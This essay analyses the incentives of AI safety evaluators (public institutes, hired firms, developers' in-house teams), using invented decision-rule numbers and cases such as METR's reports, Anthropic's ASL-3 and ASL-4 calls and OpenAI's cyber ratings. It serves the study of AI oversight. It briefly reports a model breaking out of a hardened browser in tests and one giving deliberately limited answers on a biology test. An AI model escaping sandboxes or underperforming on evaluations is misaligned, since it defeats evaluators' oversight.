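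METR takes no payment for this work. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. It lists nine evaluations between March 2023 and April 2025. Seven were partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other two covered DeepSeek models, which METR didn't need the Chinese company's permission to use because anyone could download them.

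The prospect of repeat business can tempt even an evaluator with no interest in money to soften its reports. Suppose a harsh report has a one-in-five chance of ending a partnership that would otherwise produce ten more evaluations. Publishing it then means losing two future evaluations on average, one of which might have caught something worse. The evaluator could soften a few sentences for public-spirited reasons. But if it reasons this way every time, it will keep its access and never use it to report problems candidly.

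OpenAI's approval seems to have changed little in the one case where someone has described the cuts. Lucas Sato of METR listed what the evaluators cut from their GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said that the cuts didn't affect the conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight.

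Sato's list is more specific than a general assurance, but he works for one of the parties. If a developer did make an evaluator weaken a finding, a confidentiality agreement would help keep this secret, so the absence of a known case is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A developer can also weaken a report without changing its conclusions, because a warning is much easier to dismiss if the best evidence for it has to stay private. For a wider report in May 2026, METR let Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI approve the non-public evidence it used.

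Evaluators that charge for their work have a further reason to please developers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company being evaluated may pay the evaluator or buy other services from it. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for independent work, which cover access to models, payment that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside. Developers still have a lot of choice about whether to invite outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate".

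An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common fund for evaluations, so that no evaluator depends financially on the company it is testing. An evaluator would then be less likely to lose future payments after a harsh report. The industry would still influence the total budget, especially since the article proposes that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, and the fund would not give evaluators access to models.

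Public evaluators may come to depend on developers too. As part of the settlement over Fable 5, Anthropic promised the American government early access to important new models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and a lot of computing power for tests and research. The evaluators can do much better work with this help, and they would miss it if it stopped.

A developer has the most leverage over its own employees. Williams and Scurrell argue that companies design their internal evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, and they conclude that self-evaluation can't ensure safety. But commercial pressure doesn't always determine the result. OpenAI rated its own GPT-6 Astra as Critical, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests.

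### Why a developer might want a strict evaluator

A developer whose model helps cause a disaster can expect lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. Developers therefore have their own reasons to want an evaluator who finds dangers before release, and they may welcome some restrictions that look like a burden.

Anthropic's behaviour partly supports this. In the month before it launched Fable 5, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards. It also deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. Even in its statement disputing the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. It is easy to support such a power in general, particularly while objecting to how the government has just used it. The filters are better evidence, because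 Anthropic chose them before any order and paying customers complained about them.

But a developer's interest in safety is limited to the harm it expects to pay for. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of doing $20 billion of damage, while withholding it would lose $600 million of benefits, half of which would go to the developer. The expected damage is $1 billion, more than the lost benefits, so it is right to withhold the model. But if the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $100 million, less than the $300 million it would give up, so it would do better with an evaluator who clears the model.

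How much of the damage the developer bears also depends on whether anyone traces the harm to its model. The developer has good reason to want strict tests for accidents that people can quickly trace to it, like the break-in at Hugging Face, but much less reason to want them for harms that nobody will connect with any particular model.

Competition adds to this pressure. A developer that accepts a strict evaluator can lose customers to rivals that don't, whereas each company loses less business under a rule that binds them all. After the June dispute, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. A company could sincerely want this and still press its own evaluator to clear its models in the meantime.

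## Which pressure prevails for which evaluator

Fear of blame can make an evaluator too strict, as critics of drug regulation argue, while fear of complaints can make one too lax, as it does for the less able regulators in Leaver's model. The same formula covers both cases.

Start with what would be best for society. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *B* the benefit people lose if the evaluator restricts a harmless model, and *H* the harm if it clears a dangerous one. On average, restricting is better when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as

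*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If *B* is 1 and *H* is 9, society should restrict any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. *H* is a net figure, because even a dangerous model has good uses, so a model that does 10 units of damage and brings 1 unit of benefit has an *H* of 9.

A purely self-interested evaluator cares only about what each mistake would cost it personally. That cost is the mistake's exposure multiplied by the penalty if the mistake is exposed. If *M* is this cost for a missed danger and *F* is the cost for a false alarm, the evaluator restricts when

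*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The harm to the public has dropped out of the formula, except where it affects the penalty.

### Three invented evaluators

The following numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

A public institute has a 50% chance of being blamed for a missed danger, with a penalty of 10. Its false alarms have only a 5% chance of being discovered, with a penalty of 2.

A firm hired by the developer has only a 10% chance of being blamed for a missed danger, with a penalty of 5. But the developer can rerun the firm's tests, so a false alarm has a 60% chance of being exposed. The penalty for a false alarm is 3, mostly in lost contracts.

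The developer's own team has a 30% chance of being blamed for a missed danger, with a penalty of 10, and a 20% chance of being exposed for a false alarm, with a penalty of 1. Any restriction also carries a penalty of 1 for the team, whether or not the model is dangerous, because it delays a launch that colleagues have worked on for months. The team therefore restricts when 3*p* is greater than 0.2(1 − *p*) + 1.

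| Evaluator | Cost of a missed danger (*M*) | Cost of a false alarm (*F*) | Restricts when *p* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society's best rule | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Public institute | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 | 2% |
| Hired firm | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 78% |
| Developer's own team | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, plus 1 for any restriction | 37.5% |

The institute is too strict and the other two are too lax, although all three may agree on how dangerous a model is. If they all put the chance that it is dangerous at 20%, the institute would restrict the model and the others would clear it.

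With these numbers, lax evaluators can do more damage per mistake. If the institute restricts a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, society loses 0.95 units of expected benefit to prevent 0.45 units of expected harm, a net loss of 0.5. If the firm clears a model with a 50% chance of being dangerous, the net loss is 4 units. But the total damage also depends on how many models there are at each level of risk. If nearly all new models had between a 2% and 10% chance of being dangerous, the institute would wrongly restrict nearly all of them, while the firm would correctly clear them.

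When several evaluators judge the same model and any of them can block a release, the strictest cut-off applies, here 2%. If the developer needs only one clearance and can choose where to get it, the most lenient applies, here 78%.

A law that fixed the cut-off at 10% wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. If the firm believed a model had a 50% chance of being dangerous, it could still write 5% in its report.

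### What would reverse each bias

The institute would become too lax if more than 28% of its false alarms came to light, instead of 5%. If 40% did, for example, its cut-off would rise to 14%.

The institute's bias would also reverse if missed dangers became hard to trace. Its cut-off is again 14% when the chance of discovery is 6%, as in the earlier four-step example, and about 2% when the chance is 43%, as for a large and obvious attack. The same institute could therefore be too strict about ransomware and too lax about the theft of industrial designs.

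The hired firm is much harder to correct. Even if every missed danger came to light and the firm took the blame each time, its cut-off would fall only to 26%. The firm would become too strict only if its penalty for a false alarm fell from 3 to less than 0.1. Paying evaluators from a common fund might lower the penalty that far, but only if the developer also lost its power to choose the firm.

The calculation may even overstate the firm's willingness to restrict models, because it assumes that the developer punishes only false alarms. If the developer were just as likely to drop the firm over a correct warning as over a false alarm, the firm would never restrict anything, because any restriction would carry an expected loss of 1.8, compared with only 0.5 for clearing a model that was certainly dangerous.

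Removing the fixed cost of a restriction is enough to make the developer's own team slightly too strict, because the team's cut-off falls from 37.5% to about 6%. A rule that delayed rival launches equally might remove much of that cost. Alternatively, the cut-off would fall to just under 10% if the penalty for a missed danger rose from 10 to 40, perhaps because courts held developers liable for more of the damage.

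### Conscience, catastrophe and short careers

Most evaluators presumably care about more than their own careers. Suppose each of the three counts society's losses in full alongside its own, on the same scale. The cut-off then becomes 7% for the institute, 23% for the firm and 17% for the developer's team. This removes most of each evaluator's bias but doesn't change its direction.

Conscience matters most for the largest disasters, because penalties can't grow in proportion to the harm. An official who would lose her job over an attack that killed ten people would lose the same job over one that killed ten thousand. If *H* rises from 9 to 999, society's cut-off falls to 0.1%, but the purely self-interested institute still restricts only above 2%. The same incentives that made it too strict about ordinary hacking now make it far too lax about catastrophes. With a full conscience, its cut-off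 would also fall to about 0.1%.

An official who will leave her job soon has less reason to worry about harms that surface slowly. Suppose that the institute's missed dangers still have a 50% chance of exposure, but only a tenth of those exposures happen before the responsible official leaves. The chance that a missed danger is exposed while she is in the job is then 5%, and her cut-off is 17%. A developer's complaint arrives within days, so leaving after two years doesn't protect her from it. Short tenure therefore makes leniency more likely, at least where developers complain quickly and harms surface slowly.

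Many evaluators also give advice but don't make the final decision. At OpenAI, for instance, a Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership review the test results and decide how to classify a model. An adviser who recommends restriction and is overruled can cite that advice in their defence after a disaster, unlike one who recommended release. We should therefore expect advisers to warn more readily than they would if they made the decision themselves, and leaders to discount their warnings.

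If leaders overrule an adviser's warning and release a model that proves harmless, everyone can see that the warning was a false alarm. An adviser doesn't face this risk when leaders follow the warning, so one whom they often overrule has more reason to be accurate than one whose warnings they always follow.

### "Cannot rule out"

Besides the two verdicts discussed so far, an evaluator can in practice leave the question open. In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having decided that the model needed them.

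Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. The baseline protections are called ASL-2, and the next level is ASL-3. A model needs ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, a model also needs them if the company hasn't yet determined that it is sufficiently far below that level of capability, so uncertainty about a model leads to stricter protections.

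Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company was still working out whether ASL-3 was necessary for Opus 4. The model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic noted that deciding this takes longer as a model gets closer to the threshold.

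But Anthropic had already decided, after launching Sonnet 3.7, to give its next most advanced model the stricter safeguards even if it had not established that they were needed. It wanted to have them ready before they became essential and to start improving them. The use of these safeguards for Opus 4 is therefore weak evidence of what the model's tests showed.

It is hard to see what could prove the verdict wrong. If someone showed that Opus 4 couldn't have helped a novice make a weapon, Anthropic could reply that it had never claimed the model could, and if someone showed the opposite, that this was why it had added the safeguards. Other verdicts in the same report could be proved wrong, such as Anthropic's conclusions that Opus 4 did not need the still stricter ASL-4 protections and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach the ASL-3 threshold.

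Vague wording can have other advantages for a developer. In a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a commenter asked how a model that has "reached" ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic merely treats as if it had, and whether the distinction meant that Anthropic hadn't technically broken an earlier commitment.

Still, the verdict may have been honest, and the restriction was fairly mild. The new filters initially covered only biological weapons, and vetted users could get exemptions. Anthropic also said it might remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, though the announcement gave no deadline for deciding.

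OpenAI reached a similar verdict in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but couldn't rule it out.

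The uncertainty came from the design of the tests. OpenAI used hacking puzzles, a set of flaws in real web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. A model that fails any of these tests probably isn't High. But a model that passes all three may not be High either, because the puzzles test isolated skills and the simulated networks have no defenders who could interrupt an attack. So passing all three justifies no stronger warning than "cannot rule out."

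GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. According to OpenAI, its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not been consistent enough. On the web-application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, that is a difference of about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI considered other evidence too, but a gap that small is a poor basis for treating one model as possibly dangerous and the other as cleared. If OpenAI had stated a probability that each model was dangerous, the change would have looked as gradual as it probably was.

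### From doubt to a firmer verdict

OpenAI's 7 August verdict on GPT-6 Astra shows that a company can resolve this kind of doubt, at least about capability. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Astra had by then scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

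After 25 days, outsiders therefore had a definite claim to check. OpenAI released the model with strong safeguards, so how much harm an unrestricted release would cause remained largely untested.

In the decision rule, the phrase "cannot rule out" reduces the penalty for a false alarm, because the evaluator never claimed that the model was dangerous. If the hired firm could use it to cut that penalty from 3 to 1, its cut-off would fall from 78% to 55%. This would be an improvement, because the firm was too lax. But the phrase would also make the institute stricter, when it was already too strict.

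The verdict doesn't always lead to more restriction, though. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company's tests could no longer rule out that the model's ability to do AI research required ASL-4 protections. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that one experimental setup achieved a 427-fold speedup on a task whose threshold was 100-fold. Anthropic still kept the model at ASL-3, relying on a survey of its own employees, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

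A survey of researchers who use a model every day may be a better test than any benchmark of whether it can do a colleague's job. But these researchers work for the company that wants to release the model, and outsiders can't reproduce their impressions as they could rerun a benchmark.

Anthropic may have treated the two cases differently because the evidence was different. Under the decision rule, another possible reason is that ASL-4 would have been more expensive. In the invented example, raising the fixed cost to the developer's team from 1 to 2 raises its cut-off from 37.5% to 69%. A company can more readily act on doubt when the safeguards are nearly ready, as they were for Opus 4, and may demand firmer evidence when they aren't.

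When Anthropic revised its safety policy in 2026, it acknowledged a "zone of ambiguity" around its capability thresholds, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*.

### Which way do AI evaluators actually lean?

Nobody has published a measurement of whether AI evaluators warn too much or clear too much, overall or for any of the three types. The numbers in the invented cases could easily be wrong, and different numbers would reverse the results. There is some indirect evidence, but it points in both directions.

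AISI, a public institute, has repeatedly underestimated AI progress in hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raises the growth in task length over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. AISI also expected its hardest simulated network to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer" than it did, as Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

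An institute that exaggerated every danger would probably not have made these mistakes. But AISI was forecasting, not deciding whether to restrict a particular model, and an institute can underestimate next year's models while being too strict about current ones. In biology, forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial with novices.

Testing methods can also err in either direction. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that it doesn't underestimate a model that is reluctant to answer. GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 8.3% of the questions on one biology test. If it would have got some of those questions wrong, this method overstates its knowledge. But Barnett and Thiergart considered it extremely likely that evaluations in 2024 were overlooking important threats or failing to draw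 out what models could do.

OpenAI's own verdicts are the best checked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the institute's hardest network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. These results fit the lower rating OpenAI had given Sol.

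However, they don't show that OpenAI's team is unbiased. By September the evidence about Astra's abilities was so strong that even a lenient evaluator might have restricted it. In the invented example, the developer's team clears models with a 20% chance of being dangerous but restricts those with a 90% chance. We would need to look at its borderline decisions to find its bias, but outsiders are least likely to know the right answer in those cases.

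Research on the incentives themselves has barely begun. Dave and colleagues simulated AI developers, an evaluator, customers, regulators and others to study what happens when the evaluator keeps its test questions secret. They didn't vary who pays the evaluator, and they present their results as hypotheses to test in the real world.

An experiment could measure how payment affects evaluators even if nobody knows which models are dangerous. Several firms would privately estimate the danger of the same borderline models, and a lottery would decide whether the developer or an independent fund chose and paid each firm. If the firms working for developers consistently gave lower estimates, the difference would be due to who chose and paid them. The experiment wouldn't show which group was closer to the truth, since the firms working for the fund might be exaggerating the danger.
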